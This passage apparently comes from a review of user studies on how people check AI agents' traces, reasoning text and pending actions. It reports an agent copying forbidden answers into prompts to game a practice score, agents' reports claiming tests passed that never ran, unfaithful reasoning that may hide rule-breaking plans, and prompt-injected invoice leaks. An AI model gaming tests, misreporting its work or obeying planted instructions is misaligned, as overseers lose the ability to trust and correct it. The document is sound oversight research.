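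The most worrying result is that people who missed an error were more confident with the checklist (4.82) than with the ordinary trace (3.64). The interval for this difference only just excludes zero (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). The result rests on 11 judgements per display, which the calculation treats as independent although the same person may have made several. It was also one of several comparisons, and one of them is fairly likely to look striking by chance. I still take it seriously because of what happened to people's doubts. With the ordinary trace, people felt surer about correct results than about the wrong ones they accepted. With the checklist they felt about equally sure of both, so they could no longer use their doubts to decide which results to look at again.

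The green ticks may be to blame, as the researchers suspect, because they were again based on the agent's own account of what it had done. One participant said of the display that "it just seems like it's 100% confident". Another expected to check only some of the requirements because there were too many. Nine participants checked the parts where they could be certain of the answer, such as the arithmetic, and people who did this often missed an error elsewhere, such as a guessed ticket price that made the total wrong even though the arithmetic was correct.

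Some features of the study probably made the two displays look more alike than they would in daily use. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which works equally well with either display, and several said they wouldn't go to that trouble for low-stakes tasks. Other features would favor the checklist, because people wrote it carefully and software that generated one would make mistakes. The enhanced trace also contained more information than the ordinary one, so the comparison wasn't matched for evidence and can't show whether the links, the highlights or the list of assumptions saved the time. Every participant complained at least once that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough, and rearranging the agent's own steps can't show whether it had.

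### Finding facts and judging the work

Zhao and colleagues came closer to matching the evidence when they compared AgentGUI, their interface for people who run many agents, with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent being checked. Both viewers offered the same five kinds of information but arranged them differently. The agent had trained a program to classify medical images in one kind of run and tried to improve the instructions for a model that answers medical questions in the other. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes. Eight participants each read one run of each kind, one in each viewer, and answered the researchers' quiz about them.

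They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and got 93 per cent right against 80 per cent. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. To test whether such differences could be chance, the researchers took each person's difference between the two viewers and considered all 256 ways of reversing the signs of the eight differences. The p-value is the share of these that give an average difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. It was 0.023 for time and 0.031 for accuracy. On questions about how the agent had spent its time, all eight people were faster with AgentGUI, which gave a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight people.

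The speed advantage is therefore fairly convincing for these eight people. The accuracy advantage is less convincing, because the dashboard's average includes one score of 50 per cent. If that score belonged to a single participant, the other seven averaged about 84 per cent. The quiz also suited the new interface, whose views match the topics of the questions. For example, AgentGUI has a chart of how the agent spent its time, while dashboard users had to work this out from message timestamps.

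In one of the four runs, the agent was supposed to improve the medical instructions by trying them on a set of practice questions. It copied the answers to those questions into the instructions, which the task forbade. The instructions then scored 100 per cent on the practice questions and 42 per cent on new ones. A reader could correctly answer quiz questions about the practice score, the length of the run and the name of the final file, and still wrongly conclude that the agent had done very well. In another run, the agent began to copy the answers too, but noticed what it was doing and rewrote the instructions. They scored only 40 per cent on the practice questions, but 45 per cent on the new ones.

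A reader answering a lookup question knows what to find and can stop on finding it. An overseer has to work out what might be wrong before looking for it, and then compare the work with something outside the trace, such as the rules of the task or the aquarium's real prices. The overseer also has no natural point at which to stop, because the fault may be something the agent failed to do. In the earlier inequality, a viewer like AgentGUI reduces the reading time t for almost anyone, but it raises the chance of detecting an error, d₁, only for people who ask the right questions.

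Even careful readers can disagree on questions that call for judgment. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Two annotators working with Zhang and colleagues reached 0.80 when they marked which steps of a run a person would need to see to verify the answer. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators reached only 0.29 when they judged whether an agent had actually verified its own work. The traces were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the low one is easy to understand, because an agent that repeats a calculation may be checking it or may be stuck in a loop. The researchers' program for detecting verification gave agents credit in both cases.

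### Taking the reader to the evidence

Making it easier to compare an agent's claims with sources outside the trace can help people judge them. Zhang and colleagues' HANSEL, the prototype that reopens the pages an agent visited, does this by highlighting the text or filter settings on each page that led to the answer. The user can correct a setting there and see what changes.

In 96 runs, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 12 steps, only three of which a person would need to check the run. The language model that selects pages for HANSEL found 86 per cent of those the annotators had marked as necessary, so it missed about one in seven. The researchers also instructed the model to leave out abandoned searches. This keeps the display short but removes some of what the Magentic-UI participants most wanted to know, which was what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

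Fourteen people checked answers to eight tasks, half of which were wrong, and corrected them where necessary. They used either HANSEL or an ordinary chat answer with source links, and both displays included the step-by-step trace. When people ended with the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the links. They rated the effort at 2.89 with HANSEL and 4.39 with the links on a 7-point scale. They ended with the correct answer in 46 of 56 attempts with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it. As in the Magentic-UI study, the time saving is clearer than any gain in accuracy.

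A larger experiment, *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), did find a gain. It tested a browser extension that highlights the text, picture or part of a map behind each claim on the page. Ninety-two people each completed eight tasks, some with highlighting and some without, and the answers they saw were a mixture of correct and wrong. Highlighting raised accuracy from 65 to 77 per cent and cut the average time from 73 to 67 seconds. With 92 participants, that 12-point difference is much harder to attribute to chance than the four-point difference in the Magentic-UI study. However, the tasks took only about a minute each, so the gain may not carry over to checking a 40-minute run. The accuracy figures also combine correct and wrong answers, so the gain could come from fewer false alarms alone.

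### A graph of the finished run

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues measured both understanding and judgement in one experiment. Their system, Trace2Flow, turns a completed run into a graph in which each box is an operation and each arrow shows data passing from one operation to the next. A reader can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step. The Magentic-UI flowchart, by contrast, showed only the order of the main actions.

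Twenty people who used agents at least once a week reviewed two or three runs each, for a total of 46 sessions. The tasks were office jobs, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. In half the sessions, participants saw a chat interface with the request, a list of completed steps and the results. In the other half, they could also open the graph.

The graph helped people understand what the agent had done. With it, they recalled 94 per cent of the main steps and answered 82 per cent of questions about the process correctly, compared with 78 and 57 per cent without it. They also judged more runs correctly with the graph, 15 of 23 (65 per cent) compared with 7 of 23 (30 per cent). This difference was significant in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks. But people with the graph still misjudged eight of 23 runs despite recalling nearly every main step,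 which suggests that overseers need more than knowledge of what an agent did.

A serious weakness of the design is that every run contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have had a perfect score. Without correct runs, it is hard to tell whether the graph made people better at finding errors or more suspicious. The results for each error make general suspicion a less likely explanation, but each cell had only five or six sessions.

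| Error in the run | Judged rightly without the graph | Judged rightly with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent recorded old customer reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

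The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. With the articles, the arrows led to the wrong places. With the books, a branch was missing, and one participant noticed that "there should be a third branch". In both cases the agent had correctly followed a mistaken request, so participants had to compare the graph with a description of what the office wanted. The error with the repeated reviews was harder to see in the graph. The agent had read the old reviews, but no arrow connected them to the step that should have filtered them out, and four of the six people with the graph overlooked the missing arrow. The graph helped little with the fictional place, because the step "evaluate candidate" looks the same whether the agent evaluates the candidate well or badly.

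The researchers also studied screen recordings to see how people had reached their judgements. Those who looked only at the results were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and both people who looked only at the graph were wrong. People who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the request or rerunning a step, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so some of this difference may arise because more careful people compared more. But without the graph, people who compared sources were still right in 6 of 10 sessions, so comparing sources may matter as much as having the graph.

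One participant who wrongly approved the CV run explained that the folder held three CVs, the spreadsheet had three rows and one row said "fit", so the participant "assumed it worked". Counting rows can quickly catch an agent that stopped halfway, but it doesn't check whether the evaluations are correct. Wu and colleagues recommend linking each step to the exact data it used and produced. A reviewer could then go straight from the word "fit" to the candidate's address in the CV, but would still have to know that the place doesn't exist.

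## Experiments on showing the answer, a summary or the full reasoning

It is hard to tell from experiments on finished agent runs how the reasoning text alone affects readers. A run gives people many things to judge at once, and in several of the experiments they could also do the task themselves in a browser. Other researchers have isolated the effect of the reasoning by asking people to judge one answer to one question, with more or less of the model's reasoning beside it.

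### Answers that readers could not check

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati wanted participants who could follow an argument but not redo it, so they recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged eight answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

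The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Unlike the leading commercial models, R1 shows users this text in full. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer, another the full reasoning text, and another a summary of that text of up to 250 words. The other two groups saw an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards. For one group, the researchers told that model to explain why the answer was correct. For the other, they asked it for reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong.

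Their main measure of trust is false trust, the share of a group's accepted answers that were wrong. A group that accepted everything would score 50 per cent.

| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements that were right | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
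| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted many more of the correct answers when they saw the full reasoning than when they saw the answer alone, and the same share of the wrong ones, so false trust fell. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, by four percentage points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusions that full reasoning raised false trust and that it makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct.

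Most of these differences are also small enough to be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to 14 points between two displays, and the widest gap in that column is 11. In the accuracy column, chance could account for about 10 points, and the widest gap is under 7. The increase in correct answers accepted with the full reasoning is slightly larger than chance could explain, but the margin would shrink if the calculation allowed for each person having made several judgements.

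The more reliable finding is that people did poorly overall. Even with money at stake and R1's full reasoning on screen, they were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In terms of the earlier cost-benefit calculation, reading does little to raise the chance of noticing an error if the reader can't tell a good step from a bad one. People who said they could not solve a problem were right 47 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 59 per cent with the full reasoning. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation (80 per cent) and worse with the full reasoning (64 per cent), perhaps because people can abandon a right answer after reading a long argument. This group was small, though, because the researchers had chosen people who were unlikely to know the answers.

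After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages are enough to recover the counts.

| Display and rating | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Full reasoning, not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |
| Summary, helpful | 55 of 66 | 44 of 62 |
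| Summary, not helpful | 11 of 34 | 7 of 38 |

People who found the full reasoning helpful accepted almost every answer. Those who found it unhelpful were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues think poor reasoning text put people off, which protected them because it came more often with wrong answers. If so, messy reasoning is a useful warning that a summary may remove. People who disliked a summary rejected most answers, right and wrong. But participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

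People shown the arguments for and against had the lowest false trust, and Palod and colleagues recommend showing these arguments as a first step. However, the model wrote objections to every answer, including the correct ones. For a correctly solved integral, its objection was that someone might forget a factor of one half, which R1 had not done. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell this routine caution from a real fault. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making people more doubtful in general, which would also explain why they accepted fewer correct answers than people shown the full reasoning.

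### Errors planted in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice faults in a model's reasoning by putting faults into it. The 800 participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

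The researchers had a model write sound reasoning for each situation, then introduced one of three kinds of error into some of it. For an omission, they deleted a step the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with another. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Two people checked a sample and confirmed the intended error in 96 per cent of cases. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

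| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5 per cent for sound reasoning are false alarms. Some people will report an error in anything, so the 39 per cent seems to overstate how often people detect the omissions.

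Readers can point to a contradiction in the text, but to catch an omission they have to work out what the argument needed and notice that it is missing. People are also used to filling in unstated steps, since most everyday arguments leave something out. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to mention, in which case they had not overlooked an error. This possibility is hard to rule out when the subject is everyday morality.

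AI models also had trouble with this task. Park and colleagues tested six models that can read images, which caught between 30 and 68 per cent of the omissions, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions. The wording of the instructions had a large effect. One model caught 31 per cent of omissions when asked generally to look for errors and 79 per cent when given a description of the error types, and in both cases it wrongly faulted 20 per cent of the sound reasoning. Asking it to look for missing steps raised detection to 90 per cent, but it then faulted half of the sound reasoning. Omissions also seem to be common outside the laboratory. When the researchers collected explanations from the same six models and had another model classify the errors, omissions were the most frequent kind for all six.

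Agreement and trust were strongly correlated, at 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Some correlation is expected, because each participant gave both ratings one after the other about the same verdict. The verdict also affected how people judged the reasoning. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the label that annotators had given the situation. When the reasoning was sound, readers reported an error in 4 per cent of cases if the verdict was correct and 27 per cent if it was incorrect. They also caught more of the planted errors when the verdict was incorrect: 48 per cent of omissions instead of 31, and 82 per cent of contradictions instead of 55. But these increases are about as large as the increase in false alarms, so disliking a verdict seems to have made people readier to report an error without making them much better at finding one.

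People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Omissions misled readers most often. In 27.5 per cent of omission cases, the reader missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, about twice the share for contradictions or hallucinations.

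The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "definitely" or "might". Readers reported an error 50 per cent of the time when the reasoning was hedged, 47 per cent when it was neutral and 41 per cent when it was confident. These figures seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so a confident tone may also have prevented some false alarms. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust, so a survey about trust would not have revealed its effect on how often readers reported errors.

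The researchers asked participants directly whether there was an error, which gave them a reason to look for one. An overseer with a queue of finished work doesn't get that prompt each time. On the other hand, the participants' verdicts had no consequences, and people may read more closely when theirs do.

### The same solution in six formats

Besides showing or hiding a model's reasoning, a developer can ask the model to lay it out differently. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) compared six layouts. In one, the model gave a fairly direct answer, and in another it worked step by step. The "majority" layout showed one of several step-by-step attempts and how many of them had agreed. In the other three, the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, split the problem into smaller problems, or filled in a reusable template.

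The researchers used arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and kept only the 27 for which all six layouts ended in the correct answer. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions. They recruited fifty people through announcements in university classes, and each person worked on three problems. One problem tested whether they understood the structure of the solution, one whether they could find an error, and one how far they would rely on the solution. They saw every problem in all six layouts, in random order.

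| Layout | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Found the step with the error | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority of attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

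Lim and colleagues emphasise that people's preferences did not match their performance. This is true of the plan, which was the most popular layout even though its readers found the faulty step only 57 per cent of the time. It is less true of the smaller-problems layout, which participants most often named as the best for locating errors and which came second of the six on that measure. This layout also had the highest false-alarm rate, but the difference between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent comes from a handful of people, because no layout had more than 50 judgements in the error task and only some of those were on correct solutions.

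There are other reasons to treat the ranking cautiously. Participants who had seen a problem in one layout already knew much of its solution when they saw it in the next. Random order spreads this advantage evenly but doesn't remove it. For the factual problems, the researchers could plant errors only in the smaller-problems and template layouts, so readers of different layouts faced different mixtures of errors. The solutions also averaged only about four steps, so a plain list needed no further organisation.

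Results on structure were poor for every layout. The researchers asked participants which step led most directly to the answer and measured how much they agreed with one another using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa. The highest score was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the plan, 60 per cent of participants named a place where the reasoning changed direction, and with the template 64 per cent did. These figures include people who named the wrong place.

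The reliance ratings are weak evidence about overreliance because all the solutions that people rated for reliance were correct. The high score for the step-by-step layout may therefore reflect justified reliance.

### When the question is too easy

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied progressive disclosure to a single answer. The software cuts R1's reasoning text into steps, and a second model groups the steps into phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, rechecking it and giving the final answer. Readers first see a one-sentence summary of each phase. They can open a phase to see smaller groups of steps, then open a group to read R1's own words. The software has two layouts, one with blocks that fill the screen and one with a timeline.

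In a study they released in November 2025, 18 people each used the blocks, the timeline and the plain text, with a different problem each time. Seventeen correctly judged the final answer with the plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to detect a better display. One problem was to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold them to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Most adults can work out the answer, 72, without R1's help.

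ReTrace made the reasoning easier to describe. Two researchers, who did not know which display each person had used, scored participants' summaries of R1's strategy from 0 to 2. The median score was 1.5 with either layout and 1 with the plain text. Participants reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX with the blocks, but the time they took did not differ significantly between displays. One participant called the plain text "a book without chapters", and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the new layouts.

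Two other results are less impressive than they look. When people estimated how much of its reasoning R1 had spent on rechecking, their typical error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, but ReTrace displays that proportion, so they only had to read it off. When they had to find the step at which R1 became confident of its answer, 13 people succeeded with the blocks, 11 with the plain text and 8 with the timeline.

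Rechecking and refinement took up 65 per cent of the steps in the problem about the clips and 88 per cent in a question about the years between two events in a medieval war. One participant noticed that R1 had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. A reader of the plain text can't know in advance that most of it repeats an answer already found. A display that folds the repetition away saves effort and loses little, as long as the second model has correctly identified it as repetition.

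### Whether the text shows how the model reached its answer

All of these experiments are limited by the fact that the reasoning on the screen may not be what produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A text can be clear and correct in every statement without being faithful. In the aquarium run, the agent might write that it had estimated the child's ticket price from the adult price when the figure really came from an old price list in the model's training data. The family could not discover this by reading more carefully.

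Researchers can test for faithfulness in special cases, for example by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Palod and colleagues cite two 2025 papers whose titles give their conclusions: *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues. They also cite work from Kambhampati's own group, which found only a loose relationship between whether the reasoning text is correct and whether the answer is correct. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the text ReTrace displays matches the model's underlying computation.

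For an overseer, this makes a flaw in the text weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. The planted-error study was designed so that half of the verdicts were correct whatever the researchers had done to the reasoning. A reader who rejected a verdict because of a planted error would have been wrong half the time. Real errors in reasoning are presumably better evidence, but how much better depends on the model and the task.

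Some researchers are more hopeful. Felder and colleagues draw on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, which describes readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The two positions are compatible if readable reasoning is useful mainly for revealing problems. An auditor learns something important when a model writes down a plan to break a rule, but innocent reasoning is much less reassuring because models sometimes leave such plans out.

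Text that is easy to read may not be faithful either, and people seem to judge explanations by how easy they are to read. In the false-trust study, participants said in 56.5 per cent of cases that the full reasoning helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, the lowest score of the four kinds of explanation. The one-sided argument scored highest, at 83 per cent, even though a different model had written it afterwards from only the problem and R1's answer, so it could not have described how R1 got there.

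Length is part of the problem. Felder and colleagues cite a measurement in which a small model derived from R1 wrote more than 15,000 tokens on average for maths questions. Summaries solve this, but a second model usually decides what to leave out. A reader who finds a step missing can't tell whether it was left out of the summary or was never in the original reasoning.

### Which findings apply to agents

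Unlike the participants in these experiments, an overseer with an agent's trace can compare what the model wrote with the recorded tool calls and results. The family with the aquarium total, for example, can open the ticket page. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who had no independent way to check an answer. Their results still apply to agents' traces when the overseer can't interpret the record, as when a customer receives a trace full of code, or when the record is so long that nobody will read it.

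The difficulty of noticing omissions very probably carries over, as the aquarium and recipe tasks suggest. A full action log makes omissions easier to find automatically, because software can compare the pages the agent opened with a list of the pages the task required. But somebody has to write that list, and experience with prompts for missing steps suggests that an overly sensitive checker will raise many false alarms.

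Contradictions were the easiest planted errors to catch, so people may notice an agent's false claims more often if the display places each claim beside the recorded result, such as the miscounted pizza order beside the actual cart. Park and colleagues' hallucination cases come closest to testing this, because the picture that disproved the invented detail was on the same screen as the reasoning. A third of readers still missed the invented detail, even though they had only one picture to check. An agent's run may produce dozens of screenshots, so the display would have to pick out the relevant one.

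The effect of agreeing with an answer probably applies to agents too, since some participants in the Magentic-UI studies read further only when the final result looked wrong. Unlike with the moral verdicts, though, most people have no prior opinion about the price of an annual aquarium pass, so they are more likely to accept a total because it looks plausible than because they already believed it.

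ReTrace's phases fit agents poorly because they describe thinking about a problem and don't include actions such as opening a page or sending a message. Felder and colleagues expect that agents with tools will need trees or graphs that also show abandoned paths and how data moves.

Tool records can show that the agent entered a figure for the five-year-old and that no page it opened contained that figure, but not why it chose that number or whether it would have stopped to ask if the family had told it that the total mattered. To learn about the agent's reasons and intentions, the overseer again has to rely on the model's own text.

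## Experiments on deciding while the agent is running

An approver can prevent harm by refusing a bad action, whereas someone reviewing a finished run can only discover the harm afterwards. But the approver has less to go on, because there is no result yet to check. The family with the aquarium question could at least ask whether the total seemed plausible, while a request to send a file to a known recipient nearly always does.

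### Permitted steps and a forbidden result

Hossain and colleagues built their ledger for cases in which no single request reveals the problem. In their invoice example, the user wants the auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent opens the invoices, which the task requires, and reads the vendor's note, which belongs to the paperwork but contains the planted instructions. It then copies invoice rows into report.csv, and the user's instruction doesn't forbid making files. Finally, it asks to send the file to an approved recipient with a permitted tool. A check of each step by itself would pass all four.

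The researchers call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

To make the connection, software records each tool call and keeps a list of the material that went into every file. The rule for a new file is:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

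Here z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are the things the agent read to make it, and L(z) is the list of everything z came from. The new file's list must include everything on its inputs' lists. The raw invoice rows therefore stay on the list for report.csv, no matter what the file is called or how many copies the agent made along the way. The ledger shows a sentence stating this directly above the decision buttons, with links to the recorded events that support it.

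The rule is deliberately cautious, and its drawback is that ancestry alone can't distinguish a permitted file of totals from a forbidden copy of the rows, since the agent has to compute the totals from those same rows. The software therefore also has to work out whether the agent summed the rows or copied them. A sentence that left this out would make a permitted summary look like a leak.

The ledger never uses the agent's own account, although asking the agent what is in the file would be simpler. A large study of programming agents suggests that this is wise. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the recorded tool calls in thousands of real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Reports are bound to be shorter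 than logs, but some also made claims that the log did not support. In one, the agent wrote that all tests had passed when it had not run any. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the recorded actions. An agent that had planned to send totals might well describe report.csv as the totals even if the file contained something else.

### Four displays for the same decision

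To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four displays. The bare prompt briefly described the pending action. The second display added the tool's exact arguments, such as the file name and recipient. The chronological log added the user's original instruction and every recorded event. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, arranged around the action's consequence. It left out the software's verdict on whether the action broke the rules, because the log did not include it either.

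Each person made 12 decisions about requests in email, cloud documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe, so each display had 120 unsafe and 120 harmless requests.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
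| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the bare prompt. Giving people more facts accounted for 22.5 points of the drop, and organising the same facts differently accounted for the other 8.3.

The gain from more facts is large, but part of it may come from the two simpler displays leaving out the user's original instruction. A security team reviewing other people's agents would also lack that instruction, but the person who wrote "summary totals only" an hour ago might remember it, and would probably do better with a bare prompt than these volunteers did. The log also added the instruction and the history together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each helped. If the instruction accounted for most of the gain,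 a designer could add one line to the prompt and leave out the log.

The benefit of organising the evidence is uncertain, although the estimate comes from a comparison in which both displays contained the same evidence, which is rare in this field. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a nine in ten chance that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals at all. By the usual formula, a study would need about 450 unsafe requests per display, nearly four times as many as this one had, to reliably detect a real drop from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent. The researchers did not register their analysis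 in advance and call it exploratory.

People were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval only just excludes zero. They found the ledger almost as tiring, so organising the evidence saved them little reading effort. They also approved two fewer harmless requests than people with the log. The difference is trivial, but the interval includes a loss of up to 10.9 points, and the researchers say they can't claim that the ledger leaves legitimate work unharmed.

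The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey a chain that passes through several files, and they suggest drawing the chain or listing its steps. That may be right, but the ledger's readers did no worse on these cases (23 per cent) than on unsafe requests in general, while the log's readers did better than usual. With 30 decisions per display, chance could explain this. In the longest runs, of 12 steps, the ledger still did better, with 13 unsafe approvals in 60 compared with 20 for the log.

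### What a prevented approval costs

The chronological log added about 22 seconds per decision compared with the bare prompt and cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 points. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends mostly on how common unsafe requests are.

Suppose an organisation's reviewers handle 1,000 requests and half are unsafe, as in the experiment. With the bare prompt, they would approve about 275 of the 500 unsafe requests. Showing them the log instead would add 22,300 seconds (6.2 hours) of review time and prevent about 112 of those approvals, or roughly 200 extra seconds for each one prevented. If only 1 per cent of the requests were unsafe, the reviewers would still need the extra 6.2 hours, because they can't know which ten to read carefully. They would prevent about 2.25 unsafe approvals, which is 2.75 extra hours for each.

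In general, if q is the share of requests that are unsafe, Δt the extra time per request and Δu the drop in the unsafe approval rate, then

time per prevented approval = Δt / (q × Δu)

| Replacing the bare prompt with | Δt | Δu | Time per prevented approval, q = 50% | Time per prevented approval, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments | 7.1 s | 11.7 points | 122 s | 1.7 hours |
| Chronological log | 22.3 s | 22.5 points | 198 s | 2.75 hours |
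| Ledger | 16.9 s | 30.8 points | 110 s | 1.5 hours |

If reading time costs $30 an hour, as in the earlier example, and half the requests are unsafe, reading the log is worthwhile when an unsafe approval costs more than $1.65. If 1 per cent are unsafe, the threshold is about $83. Leaked invoices could easily cost a company more than that, but a calendar invitation to the wrong colleague probably would not, so it makes little sense to show overseers the same screen for both requests.

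The log has another drawback, which grows as violations become rarer. People who read the log refused five more harmless requests out of 120 than people given the bare prompt. At that rate, they would refuse about 41 more out of 990 harmless requests, or 18 for every unsafe approval prevented. Five refusals are too few for a precise estimate, but if the effect is real, the agent's users would soon complain about the reviewers.

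These calculations treat median times as averages. A few very slow decisions can pull an average above the median, so the true times could be longer. The estimates are also uncertain because the study was small. Even if all the decisions were independent, the drop of 22.5 points could be anywhere from about 10 to 35, which puts the time the log requires at q = 1% between about two and six hours.

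The most doubtful assumption is that people would catch the same share of unsafe requests when these are rare. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. A reviewer who has approved 99 harmless requests in a row probably reads the hundredth less carefully, and the more unsafe requests reviewers miss, the more reviewing it takes to prevent each unsafe approval.

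### When the summary is wrong

Everyone who used the ledger in the experiment saw a correct statement of the consequence. Nobody has tested what people do when the statement is wrong or incomplete, which Hossain and colleagues call a necessary next study. The Magentic-UI findings give a reason to worry, because people with a checklist were more confident in the wrong results they accepted. An approver who has learned to trust the sentence above the buttons has little reason to open the events behind it.

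The software made some mistakes in a separate test without human participants. Of 120 pending actions that broke a rule, it flagged 107, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six because its record was incomplete. It did worse on cumulative violations, the kind the researchers designed the ledger for, catching 69 of 80 compared with 38 of 40 local ones. When the researchers removed part of the record, as might happen with a tool that doesn't report everything it does, the software caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations.

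The "unknown" verdict is a sensible safeguard, since software with only two verdicts would have to label an incomplete history safe or unsafe. But it helps only if the approver notices the gap. A ledger that shows three well-documented steps and a small note about a missing fourth might look complete to someone in a hurry.

These figures are also a reason to ask whether a person should decide at all. Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models as agents and let the software block any action that it classified as a violation or could not classify. Across 120 runs containing planted instructions, completed unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. With blocking, each agent finished four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. People with the best display approved 24 per cent of unsafe requests. The comparison favours the software, but it is loose because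 the cases were different.

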